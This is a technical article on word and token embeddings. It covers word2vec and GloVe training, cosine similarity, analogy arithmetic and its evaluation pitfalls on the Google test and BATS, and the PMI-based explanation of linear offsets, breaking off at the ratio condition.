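# Linear structure in word and token embeddings: analogy arithmetic, cosine similarity, and where linear measures of meaning fail

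## How words and texts become vectors, and what "linear" means

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that a trained model assigns to a word, a fragment of a word or a whole text. Language software computes with embeddings because spelling is a poor guide to meaning. For example, "sofa" and "couch" have only one letter in common. Many search engines rank pages by comparing the embedding of a query with the embeddings of the pages, and a chatbot first turns every piece of its input into an embedding.

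Engineers often measure how close two meanings are by the angle between their vectors. They also often treat a relation such as male to female as adding a fixed vector, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give a vector near "queen". Researchers call this structure linear because it can be described using only vector addition, scaling and projection. Whether real embeddings have it depends partly on how the vectors were produced and partly on which of several meanings of "linear" one uses.

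### Learning vectors from contexts

The methods start from the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth put this idea forward in the 1950s. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who has never seen the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, since spinach and chard appear in similar contexts.

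The most direct way to turn words into vectors is to count how often other words appear near them. In Wikipedia, "cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, while "information" appears near "pie" 5 times and near "computer" 3,325 times. A word's row of counts is a vector, but an unwieldy one, because it has an entry for every word in the vocabulary and most entries are zero.

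Word2vec, a program from Google, made short vectors of a few hundred numbers popular. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, needed less than a day to learn good ones from 1.6 billion words. The best-known variant is skip-gram with negative sampling, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, described later that year. Training begins with random vectors and moves through the text word by word. Suppose it has reached "apricot" in "a tablespoon of apricot jam". The algorithm pairs "apricot" with a real neighbour, "jam", and with a few words drawn at random, say "matrix" and "Tolstoy". It then adjusts the vectors so as to increase

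log σ(w·c) + log σ(−w·n₁) + log σ(−w·n₂)

Here w is the vector of "apricot", c that of "jam", and n₁ and n₂ those of the random words. The dot product w·c multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Calculus gives the adjustment to w as a small multiple of

(1 − σ(w·c)) c − σ(w·n₁) n₁ − σ(w·n₂) n₂

So the vector for "apricot" moves towards the one for "jam" and away from the one for "Tolstoy", and it moves further the worse the current prediction is. Even if "apricot" and "peach" never appear next to each other, their vectors end up pointing in similar directions because the two words share neighbours. Each word has two vectors, one as the target and one as a neighbour. Users commonly keep only the target vector or add the two together.

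GloVe, from Stanford, works from the counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, begin with the words "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as probable. For "water" and "fashion", which do not tell ice from steam, the ratio is close to 1. The ratio thus isolates what separates the two words, and Pennington and colleagues wanted the difference between their vectors to encode it:

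(ice − steam) · solid ≈ log 8.9 ≈ 2.2

For "gas" the same product should be about −2.5, and for "fashion" about 0. To produce such values, GloVe fits the dot product of each pair of word vectors, plus a correction for each word, to the logarithm of how often the two words occur together, giving less weight to rare pairs.

Pennington and colleagues chose vector differences because vector spaces are inherently linear, so some of GloVe's linearity is there by design. Skip-gram's linearity may also come partly from its design, since its only operation on vectors is the dot product. Mikolov and colleagues considered this possibility, but design is not the whole explanation, because they found that word vectors from recurrent neural networks, which are highly non-linear, also got better at analogy arithmetic as the training data grew.

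### Vectors that depend on the sentence

Word2vec and GloVe produce static word vectors, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, starts from static vectors and then changes them. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each one in a table with one vector per token. These vectors are called input token vectors.

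A stack of layers then rewrites the vector at each position. In every layer, the attention mechanism computes dot products between the current position and the others, turns them into weights, and adds a weighted sum of information from those other positions to the current vector. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 126 layers and uses vectors of 16,384 numbers. The result is a contextual embedding. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a chicken that did not cross the road "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". In BERT, a model that takes in the text on both sides of each token, the vector for "it" can reflect the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. A left-to-right model such as GPT-2 assigns "it" exactly the same vector in both sentences, because "tired" and "wide" come after "it".

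A language model predicts the next token by computing the dot product of the last contextual embedding, h, with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Many models use the same table for input and output vectors. If a and b are the output vectors of two candidate tokens, the logarithm of the odds between them is h·(a − b), so at this last step the difference between two token vectors acts as a direction along which one can measure h. The architecture does not guarantee this for the intermediate layers.

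### One vector for a whole text

Searching or comparing documents requires one vector per text, which a model called a text encoder produces. The encoder usually averages the contextual embeddings of all the tokens. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, averages those from the final layer. Some encoders instead keep only the vector at a special marker token. Because word order affects contextual embeddings, their average can differ between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", whereas an average of static word vectors would be the same for both.

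Predicting the next token does not by itself teach a model to place matching texts close together, so developers add contrastive training. They collect pairs that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and process many pairs in one batch. For a question q and its passage d, a common form of the training loss is

−log [ exp(cos(q, d)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, dⱼ)/τ) ]

where cos is the cosine defined below, the sum runs over all passages in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. The loss falls when the question moves towards its own passage and away from everyone else's. A batch of a thousand pairs gives each question 999 wrong answers at no extra cost, which is why, as *Yalda-Embedding* (2026) notes in presenting a Persian search model, large batches are especially valuable.

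The choice of training pairs determines what closeness between vectors means. *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026) reports that the widely used encoders E5, GTE and BGE were trained on large collections of paired web texts. *Position* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the common training sets and argues that most of them reward shared words and topics and contain little about what a speaker implies. *Neurograf v1* acknowledges a similar problem with its own 1.2 million pairs, which a model can match by overlapping vocabulary and names as well as by meaning.

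### Cosine, offset and three claims about them

As an example, we can give four words made-up vectors of two numbers each: France (1, −1), Paris (1, 1), Spain (1, 2) and Madrid (1, 4). The dot product of Spain and Madrid is 1×1 + 2×4 = 9. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is √5 ≈ 2.24 for Spain and √17 ≈ 4.12 for Madrid. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, 9/(2.24 × 4.12) ≈ 0.98. It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at a right angle, to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Frequent words have longer count vectors, so the dot product would favour them if it weren't divided by length. On the Wikipedia counts, Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between "information" and "digital" and 0.018 between "information" and "cherry".

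The offset from Spain to Madrid is Madrid − Spain, or (0, 2). The offset from France to Paris is also (0, 2), so Madrid − Spain + France equals Paris. (In trained skip-gram vectors, Mikolov and colleagues found Paris to be the nearest word to the result of this sum.) Offsets and cosines are different measurements. In the example, the cosine of France and Paris is 0, while the cosine of Paris and Spain is 0.95. Doubling Spain to (2, 4) leaves its cosine with Madrid at 0.98 but changes the offset from Spain to Madrid to (−1, 0).

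Three claims about linearity often run together in the literature.

*A relation is a constant offset.* Adding the same vector to any country's vector gives the vector for its capital. Real vectors meet this standard more often for some relations than for others. Using Google's published word2vec vectors, Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, got the right answer for 91% of comparatives (young, younger) and 35% of currencies. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, defends a weaker claim, that the pairs in a relation lie near a low-dimensional subspace, which allows the offset to vary within limits.

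*A concept is a direction.* Each concept has one vector, and projecting any word's vector onto it shows whether, or how strongly, the concept applies. A stronger version adds that moving a word's vector in that direction changes the concept and little else. Applied to neural networks in general, this idea is called the linear representation hypothesis.

Cosine similarity measures how close two words are in meaning by the angle between their vectors. A smaller angle gives a higher cosine, which indicates closer meanings. Words can be close because they are similar or because they are related. Coffee and a cup, for example, are related but not similar. In an experiment reported by Jurafsky and Martin, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg trained skip-gram with a context of two words on each side and found that the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were similar things, namely other fictional schools.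 With five words on each side, the nearest neighbours were related words, "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy".

Each claim can be true while the other two are false, as three invented layouts of the same words show.

| What holds | France | Paris | Spain | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset only | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 4) |
| Direction only | (1, −1) | (−1, 3) | (4, 1) | (5, 4) |
| Small angle only | (1, 4) | (1, 3) | (4, 1) | (4, 2) |

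In the constant-offset layout, all four words lie on one vertical line, in the order France, Paris, Spain, Madrid. Adding (0, 2) turns each country into its capital, but no cut-off on the line separates the countries from the capitals. Angles are also misleading, since Paris is closer in angle to Spain than to France.

In the direction layout, the second number is above 2 for both capitals and below 2 for both countries. But the steps from country to capital differ, so Madrid − Spain + France comes to (2, 2), far from Paris at (−1, 3). The vectors for France and Paris point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.89.

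In the small-angle layout, each capital's nearest neighbour is its own country, with a cosine of at least 0.98. But the step from country to capital goes up for Spain and down for France. The segment joining the two countries also crosses the segment joining the two capitals, so no straight line can separate the countries from the capitals.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and are never this tidy, but the same reasoning applies. Success at analogies is not evidence that cosine similarity measures meaning, and concepts may still be directions even if cosine similarity measures meaning poorly.

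### What a vector contains and what cosine picks up

When two texts that differ in meaning get nearly the same cosine score, either the encoder left the difference out of the vectors, or the difference is there but has little effect on the cosine.

Suppose an encoder gives a favourable review of a phone the vector (10, 1) and an unfavourable review of the same phone (10, −1), with the topic in the first number and the verdict in the second. Their dot product is 100 − 1 = 99, both lengths are √101, and the cosine is 0.98. By that measure the reviews are almost the same text, although the second number separates them without error. Cosine gives every dimension the same say, so a feature that takes up little of a vector's length can hardly move it. (A high cosine may also mean little for another reason, anisotropy: some models crowd all their embeddings into a few directions, and even unrelated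 texts then score high.)

A linear classifier can distinguish the two faults. It computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold and no otherwise. Training on labelled examples sets the weights, so the classifier can learn to ignore the topic and use only the verdict. If it then does well on texts that were not in its training data, the vectors contain the information along a single direction. If it does badly, the information may be missing or in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or there may have been too few examples.

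Good results also need careful interpretation, because a classifier can succeed on vocabulary alone. Sun and colleagues tested 14 embedding models on seven datasets of implied meaning, such as a speaker's stance or a presupposition, partly with classification tasks and partly by choosing the label with the nearest embedding. The best model averaged 75.2% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for a baseline that records only which tokens occur in a text and 44.8% for random guessing. Token occurrence was therefore enough to achieve more than half of the best model's lead over chance. Minimal pairs, which are texts that differ only in the feature being tested, remove most of the help that vocabulary gives.

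## The king and queen test: answering analogies with vector arithmetic

Most of the evidence for constant offsets comes from analogy tests. A typical question is "man is to woman as king is to what?" A program takes the offset from "man" to "woman", adds it to the vector for "king", and returns the nearest word. With good static word vectors, it answers about three in four questions correctly on the best-known test. It is hard to tell how much of that score comes from the offsets, because the program isn't allowed to return the words in the question and because related words often lie close together.

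### How the test came about

Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported the regularity in 2013. They had trained a recurrent neural network on 320 million words of broadcast news. They did not train it on analogies, but offsets such as apples − apple and cars − car were similar. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reprints some of the results. On a test of grammatical forms, the network's best vectors answered 39.6% of the questions correctly. The best vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses word counts, answered 16.5% correctly, and guessing would get a small fraction of 1% right.

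Mikolov and colleagues then built a broader test, now called the Google test. They wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into questions. A list of 68 American cities and their states, for example, gave about 2,500 questions. The full test has 19,544 questions, of which 8,869 cover five semantic relations, such as country and currency, and 10,675 cover nine grammatical ones, such as adjective and comparative. Only the expected word is correct, so even a synonym counts as a mistake.

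Skip-gram vectors of 640 numbers scored 55% on the semantic questions and 59% on the grammatical ones, while a recurrent network scored 9% and 36%. Scores rose with more text. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) trained vectors on about 5 billion words and got 75.1% with skip-gram and 79.6% with GloVe.

### The scoring rule

Call the four words a, b, c and d, so that a is to b as c is to d. In the usual version, the program first scales every word vector to length 1. It computes b − a + c and takes the cosine of the result with every word in the vocabulary. Then it strikes a, b and c off the list and returns the remaining word with the highest cosine. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named this rule 3CosAdd and rewrote it in a more revealing form. For a candidate d of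 length 1,

cos(d, b − a + c) = (d·b − d·a + d·c) / |b − a + c|

The denominator is the same for every candidate, and the dot product of two vectors of length 1 is their cosine. So the program returns the word with the largest

cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)

For the king question, the rule selects a word similar to "woman" and "king" and dissimilar to "man". This form of the rule uses three similarities and no offset. It also treats b and c alike, so "man is to woman as king is to what?" and "man is to king as woman is to what?" always get the same answer.

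When a program adds cosines, one large term can outweigh the other two. Levy and Goldberg give the example "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", using vectors they built directly from word counts in Wikipedia. Each entry is the word's PMI with one context word, the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than chance predicts, with negative values set to zero.

| Candidate | Cosine with England | Cosine with London | Cosine with Baghdad | Sum (3CosAdd) | Product (3CosMul) |
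|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

Iraq is more like England, since both are countries, but those cosines are so small that Mosul's closeness to Baghdad settles the sum. Levy and Goldberg therefore proposed a multiplicative rule, 3CosMul, which picks the word with the largest

cos(d, b) × cos(d, c) / (cos(d, a) + 0.001)

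The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Multiplying amounts to adding logarithms, which magnifies differences between small cosines, and Iraq now wins. (Cosines between word2vec vectors can be negative, so for those Levy and Goldberg first turn each cosine x into (x + 1)/2.)

On the Google test, the new rule raised the accuracy of Levy and Goldberg's skip-gram vectors from 62.7% to 66.7% and that of their count vectors from 45.1% to 68.2%. The count vectors, which involved no neural training, did as well as word2vec. Levy and Goldberg concluded that word2vec preserves a pattern already present in the counts. Theories of why offsets align start from this idea.

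Levy and Goldberg also tried a rule closer to the idea of a constant offset. It picks the word d for which d − c points most nearly in the same direction as b − a, regardless of how near d is to c. Accuracy on the Google test fell to 14.5%. They attribute this to the rule favoring feminine words for "king" without favoring royal ones. When the program only had to rank word pairs supplied by people, so that every candidate was at least a related word, the direction rule scored 44.8% and 3CosAdd scored 38.5%. Offsets therefore carry information about relations, but on the Google test the program also depends heavily on the answer being close to c.

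### From the Google test to BATS

Accuracy on the Google test varies widely between relations, which an overall score doesn't show. With 3CosMul, Levy and Goldberg's skip-gram vectors correctly answered 90.5% of the questions about the capitals of common countries, 86.1% of the comparatives and 14.6% of the currencies. In many of the errors, the program gave the same wrong word to different questions, such as "Fresno", which it returned 82 times for questions about cities and states.

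Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, pointed out that 57% of the Google test's semantic questions concern a single relation, between capitals and countries. They built a more balanced set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set or BATS, with 40 relations of 50 word pairs each. Combining every pair with every other pair of its relation gives 98,000 questions. BATS accepts several answers where several are right, so both "mammal" and "canine" will do as the class to which a dog belongs. Its relations fall into four types of ten. Drozd and colleagues report these accuracies for GloVe with 3CosAdd:

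| Type of relation | Examples | GloVe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student–students, strong–stronger | 59.9% |
| Encyclopedic knowledge | Athens–Greece, dog–bark, actor–actress | 31.5% |
| Dictionary relations | sofa–couch, clean–dirty, car–engine | 10.9% |
| Word formation | able–unable, bake–baker | 10.2% |

The average is 28.1%. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) contrast GloVe's score of under 30% on BATS with the 75% its developers reported on analogy tests. They conclude that whether linear structure appears depends on the model, the test set and the relation.

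Those two figures come from different sets of GloVe vectors, but the drop is just as steep with a single set. Gladkova and colleagues trained one GloVe model that scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS. Part of the drop comes from how the scores are weighted. Drozd and colleagues' GloVe vectors score 79.6% on the Google test if every question counts equally, but 67.8% if every relation counts equally, as in BATS. That accounts for about 12 of the 51 points between the two tests. The rest comes from the harder relations in BATS.

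Results vary widely even within one type of relation. A model that Gladkova and colleagues built from compressed word counts found 77% of capitals but could not match a single animal with its shelter. Scores on synonyms were also low, which seems odd at first because the same kinds of vectors do well on tests of word similarity. One common mistake was to return another form of an input word. For "cherry is to red as potato is to what?", the program would return "potatoes". *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review of analogy research, reports a similar divide, with models generally doing worse on test sets made up only of semantic relations than on sets that include grammatical ones.

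### The words the program may not return

Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that they discard the question's own words during the search. Nearly all later work has kept this restriction, and the scores depend on it. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed the restriction and found that the word nearest to b − a + c was c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%. For example, the nearest word to king − man + woman is usually "king".

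An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this can happen. In it, "car" is (10, 0), "cars" is (10, 2), "road" is (10, −5), and the offset from "apple" to "apples" is only (0, 0.5). Adding the offset to "car" gives (10, 0.5), whose cosine is 0.999 with "car", 0.989 with "cars" and 0.871 with "road". The nearest word is "car", but if the program is not allowed to return it, it returns "cars" and is marked correct. It would also return "cars" if the offset pointed the wrong way. Subtracting (0, 0.5) gives (10, −0.5), which still has a higher cosine with "cars" (0.970) than with "road" (0.916).

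For vectors of length 1 there is an exact condition. Subtracting c's dot product with b − a + c from d's shows that d beats c only if

(b − a)·(d − c) > 1 − cos(c, d)

The squared length of d − c is 2(1 − cos(c, d)). So if the two offsets are equally long, d wins only when the angle between them is less than 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5). An offset can therefore fail by being too short or by pointing in the wrong direction.

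Rogers and colleagues thought the problem was that offsets are typically small. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) dispute this in *Analogies minus analogy test*. They found that offsets in Google's published word2vec vectors are about as long as the word vectors themselves, but that two offsets from the same relation are far from parallel. Their average cosine is about 0.3 for inflections and lower for the other relation types in BATS. By the condition above, that is usually too low for the result to be closer to the right answer than to c.

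The restriction makes a large difference to published scores. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, found that GloVe vectors of 300 numbers fell from 71.9% to 19.4% on the Google test once the program could return the input words. GloVe vectors of 50 numbers fell only from 46.2% to 30.4%, so the restriction can change which of two sets of vectors scores higher.

The restriction is defensible because a person solving an analogy would not repeat a word from the question either. Linzen grants this, but objects that a rule of thumb built into the program cannot count as evidence about the geometry of the vectors. The restriction can also exclude the right answer, as in Rogers and colleagues' example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the program cannot answer "white".

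### "Man is to doctor as woman is to doctor"

This restriction matters because researchers and journalists have used analogies, such as the famous "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", to show that word vectors absorb social prejudice. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, reran such queries on Google's word2vec vectors, with and without the restriction.

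| Query | Inputs excluded | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to | homemaker | computer programmer |

Both 3CosAdd and 3CosMul gave these answers. The standard software could never have returned "doctor", so Nissim and colleagues argue that it is unfair to call the vectors biased because the software returned something else. On the Google test, allowing the input words as answers reduced the accuracy of 3CosAdd from 74% to 21% and that of 3CosMul from 75% to 47%.

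However, the answer "doctor" is weak evidence of fairness, because the rule usually returns one of the input words when they are allowed as answers, whatever the topic. Nissim and colleagues do not claim that the vectors are free of bias, and they cite other methods that find it. They conclude that analogies are probably the wrong tool for measuring bias.

Nissim and colleagues also found that researchers' choices affected which analogies were published. In one 2019 paper on bias, the researchers picked striking words from further down the list of answers. When Nissim's team reran a query that the paper had completed with "warzone", that word ranked 7,172nd on average.

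### How far the program gets without the offset

If closeness between related words produces some of the correct answers, simpler rules should produce them too. Linzen tested several such rules on skip-gram vectors, excluding the input words. 3CosAdd got 60% of the Google test right. Leaving out a and returning the word nearest to b + c got 31%, and taking the nearest neighbour of c got 24%. On plurals, the nearest neighbour alone got 70%, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it got 45%. A high score on plurals may therefore mean only that words like "banana" and "bananas" lie close together. The simple rules did badly on superlatives, so success there is better evidence for an offset.

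Linzen also reversed the questions. If the step from city to state is a constant offset, the step from state to city is the same vector with its sign changed, and both directions should work equally well. Accuracy instead fell in most relations, by 11 points on average. It dropped from 90% to 53% for the capitals of common countries, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and states. Several of the American cities share a state, so their offsets can hardly all be equal, but that doesn't explain the drop for capitals. Across relations, changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with changes in how often the nearest neighbour was the right answer.

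Even so, 3CosAdd beat the simple rules in every relation, so the offset contributed something. Its contribution depended on how Linzen had trained the vectors. With a context of two words on each side, 3CosAdd had its lowest overall score, 53%, but its largest lead over the nearest-neighbour rule, 42 points. With ten words on each side, the score was 58% and the lead 33 points, so choosing vectors by overall accuracy would have meant rejecting those with the most consistent offsets.

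Rogers and colleagues examined the effect of closeness directly on BATS, using the developers' released GloVe and word2vec vectors. Accuracy fell as the distance between c and the correct answer grew, and 3CosMul showed the same trend. They argue that this is a problem for any general method, because a word takes part in hundreds of relations and cannot be close to all its partners. On this view, a test score partly depends on whether the relations in the test happen to link words whose vectors are close together.

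Distance cannot explain every failure, though. Rogers and colleagues tested whether ten example pairs with the prefix "re-" would lead from "marry" to "remarry". The distance between those two words was the same each time, so only the offset varied. The pair "apply" and "reapply" gave the correct answer. The other nine gave wrong answers, including "fiancée" for "acquire" and "reacquire", "marries" for "appear" and "reappear", and "marrying" for "adjust" and "readjust". The margins were often tiny, which suggests that these offsets share a direction but differ enough to change the answer.

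Schluter's more basic objection is that nothing in training should make vectors encode analogies. Suppose that "Frenchman", "Spaniard" and "Dane" form one cluster and "French", "Spanish" and "Danish" another. Swapping the vectors of "Frenchman" and "Spaniard" would leave the average similarity within their cluster unchanged but break the analogies between people and languages. This shows that clustering alone is not enough for analogies. But training also adjusts each word's vector to the particular words that occur near it, and "Frenchman" and "Spaniard" have different neighbours, so the swap would normally make the model's predictions worse.

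Schluter is also sceptical of the familiar diagrams in which parallel lines join countries to their capitals. These diagrams use principal component analysis to project the vectors onto the two directions in which they vary most. If the countries form one cluster and the capitals another, the lines between them will tend to look parallel even if the individual pairs don't match up. Scaling the vectors to length 1 also raises the scores. It took the 300-number GloVe vectors from 65.3% to 71.9%.

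### Averaging over pairs and measuring the offsets

A poor score on 3CosAdd does not prove that the vectors lack the relation, because the offset from a single example pair also includes differences specific to those two words. Drozd and colleagues note that Queen is also a rock band, so the difference between "king" and "queen" includes more than gender. They replaced the single offset with an average over nearly all of a relation's pairs, leaving out the pairs being tested. With GloVe on BATS, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 34.4%. Encyclopedic relations gained most, from 31.5% to 44.8%, while word formation rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%. The gains suggest that many pairs share an offset that differences between individual words obscure.

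Drozd and colleagues improved accuracy by abandoning the offset. To answer "what is to France as Tokyo is to Japan?", their method, LRCos, first trains a linear classifier to tell capitals from other words, using Tokyo, Beijing and other known capitals as positive examples and countries and random words as negative ones. It then multiplies each word's probability of being a capital by the word's cosine similarity to "France" and returns the word with the highest product. On skip-gram vectors, LRCos raised accuracy from 61.0% to 87.2% for inflections and from 11.2% to 45.6% for word formation.

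This result is better evidence that a concept is a direction than that a relation is a constant offset. LRCos requires capitals to share something that a weighted sum can detect and Paris to be near France, but the offset from country to capital can differ for each pair. Rogers and colleagues found that LRCos does just as well when the input words are allowed as answers, so it does not depend on excluding them, as 3CosAdd does. It still does worse when the answer is far from the input word, and it helps little with synonyms (15.4% for dictionary relations as a whole), which do not form a class of their own.

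Fournier and colleagues stopped asking analogy questions and measured whether the offsets are parallel. Their measure has to deal with the same confusion as Schluter's diagrams. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, every step from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the wrong step from France to Beijing. So they compared the cosines between correct offsets with the cosines between offsets from randomly shuffled pairs. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two correct offsets, picked at random, are more parallel than two shuffled ones. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For Google's word2vec vectors on BATS they report:

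| Type of relation | 3CosAdd, inputs excluded | 3CosAdd, inputs allowed | Mean cosine of offsets | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic knowledge | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

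All four types of relation score above chance, and Fournier and colleagues conclude that the vectors do encode linguistic regularities as directions, even though the standard test detects them poorly. The evidence is strong for inflections but much weaker for encyclopedic relations, which include capitals and male-female pairs. Shuffling the encyclopedic pairs lowers their mean cosine only from 0.198 to 0.170, so most of the parallelism comes from the positions of the two groups of words and little from matching the right words. Both figures are averages over ten relations, and individual relations can differ considerably.

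The analogy test and the direct measure can also rank sets of vectors differently. Numberbatch, whose vectors draw on a hand-built database of facts, gets only 36.0% of inflections right with 3CosAdd but has the highest pairing consistency (0.924) of the six sets in the study. The input token vectors of BERT and GPT-2 reach 0.821 and 0.651 on inflections, so the regularity also appears outside word2vec and GloVe.

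### Comparing the arithmetic with human judgement

The arithmetic is older than word2vec. In 1973, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that people solve analogies by completing a parallelogram in a mental space, and found that this worked for a small set of animal names. In *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), Peterson, Chen and Griffiths tested the proposal with word2vec and GloVe vectors. This comparison with people avoids some of the quirks of the Google test, because people have no vocabulary list from which to strike out words.

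The researchers first collected about 30 human answers to each of 858 analogy questions. On average, the most popular answer drew only about half of the responses. The vectors predicted the answers well, but the offset added little. Ranking words by their similarity to c, the third word of the analogy, placed people's answers slightly higher overall than the full parallelogram rule did. The parallelogram was marginally better at predicting the single most popular answer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

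People in a hurry might name any word related to c, so Peterson and colleagues also asked participants to compare two word pairs, such as "kitten, cat" and "chick, chicken", and rate from 1 to 7 how similar the two relationships were. They then compared these ratings with the cosine between the two offsets. Agreement was best for relations between an agent and an instrument, such as farmer and tractor. For synonyms and opposites, the cosine failed completely. Synonyms are a natural exception, because "car, auto" and "buy, purchase" are alike in that the words in each pair are close together, so their offsets should be short and the direction hardly matters.

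Some human judgements conflict with any fixed offset, however well one trains the vectors. The cosine between two offsets is the same whichever comes first, but people's ratings of how similar two relations are sometimes depend on the order. People gave "angry, smile" and "exhausted, run" an average similarity of 4.76 when "angry, smile" came first and 2.36 when "exhausted, run" came first. Anger makes people less likely to smile, as exhaustion makes them less likely to run. But someone who sees "exhausted, run" first may think instead that running causes exhaustion, which doesn't fit the other pair because smiling does not cause anger. Order had a significant effect in 75 of 500 comparisons, whereas chance would produce about 25.

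Peterson and colleagues also wrote twelve sets of three word pairs in which they expected the middle pair to have two meanings. "Nurse, patient" goes well with "mother, baby" because both involve care, and "mother, baby" goes well with "frog, tadpole" because both involve offspring, but "nurse, patient" does not go with "frog, tadpole". If each pair had one fixed offset, and the middle pair's offset were close to the other two, those two could not be far from each other. People's ratings violated this constraint significantly in nine of the twelve sets. This shows that people read a different relation into the same two words depending on what they compare them with, but not how often that happens, because the researchers chose the sets to produce violations. A single vector for each word cannot reproduce this effect, although Peterson and colleagues leave open whether the parallelogram rule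 could work with vectors that change with the context.

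## Why the arithmetic works: word counts behind king, man, woman and queen

Offsets such as woman − man and queen − king are more parallel in word2vec and GloVe than expected by chance, although neither method is trained to solve analogies. In 2015 Lee called it a mystery that very different training methods, some of them highly non-linear, produce similar linear structure. Researchers have since traced much of this structure to the fact that all these methods compress statistics about which words occur near each other. If gender changes a word's neighbours in the same way for royalty as for everyone else, the offset from "king" to "queen" should equal the offset from "man" to "woman". Researchers disagree about why text would have this property and how much of it survives the compression.

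### Word2vec and the table of PMI values

Most of the theories use pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For a word w and a neighbour x,

PMI(w, x) = log [ p(w, x) / (p(w) p(x)) ] = log [ p(x | w) / p(x) ]

Here p(w, x) is the probability that a pair of neighbouring words, drawn at random from the text, is w and x. The conditional probability p(x | w) is the share of x among the words near w. If "crown" makes up 1 in 10,000 words of a text but 1 in 500 of the words near "king", it is 20 times as common there as chance predicts, and the PMI of the two words is log 20 ≈ 3.0. PMI is zero when two words occur independently and negative when they occur together less often than chance predicts.

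In a second paper from 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that word2vec approximates a table of these values. Consider one word w and one neighbour x, and call the dot product of their vectors t. Let n be the number of times x really occurs near w, and m the number of times training draws x at random as a false neighbour of w. Everything that this pair contributes to the training objective is

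n log σ(t) + m log σ(−t)

The slope of this expression is n σ(−t) − m σ(t), which is zero when σ(t)/σ(−t) = n/m. Since σ(t)/σ(−t) equals eᵗ, the best value of t is log(n/m). With 200 real occurrences and 50 random draws, for example, it is log 4 ≈ 1.4. If training draws k random words for every real neighbour, m is k times the number of joint occurrences that chance predicts. The best dot product is therefore

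w·x = PMI(w, x) − log k

Factorisation means writing one large table as the product of two smaller ones. Here the smaller tables hold the word vectors and the neighbour vectors. Word2vec factorises the large table implicitly, without ever building it.

Real vectors only approximate this result. It requires every dot product to take its best value independently of the others, which is possible only if the vectors contain enough numbers. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the table had about 36 billion cells. With one random word per real neighbour, the training objective was 29% away from its best possible value for vectors of 500 numbers and 7% away for vectors of 1,000. Training also reproduces frequent pairs more closely than rare ones, because errors on frequent pairs count more in the objective.

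### The ratio condition

Pennington and colleagues designed GloVe around ratios of probabilities, and the same ratios give a condition for analogies. Suppose that for every word x in the vocabulary

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) = p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

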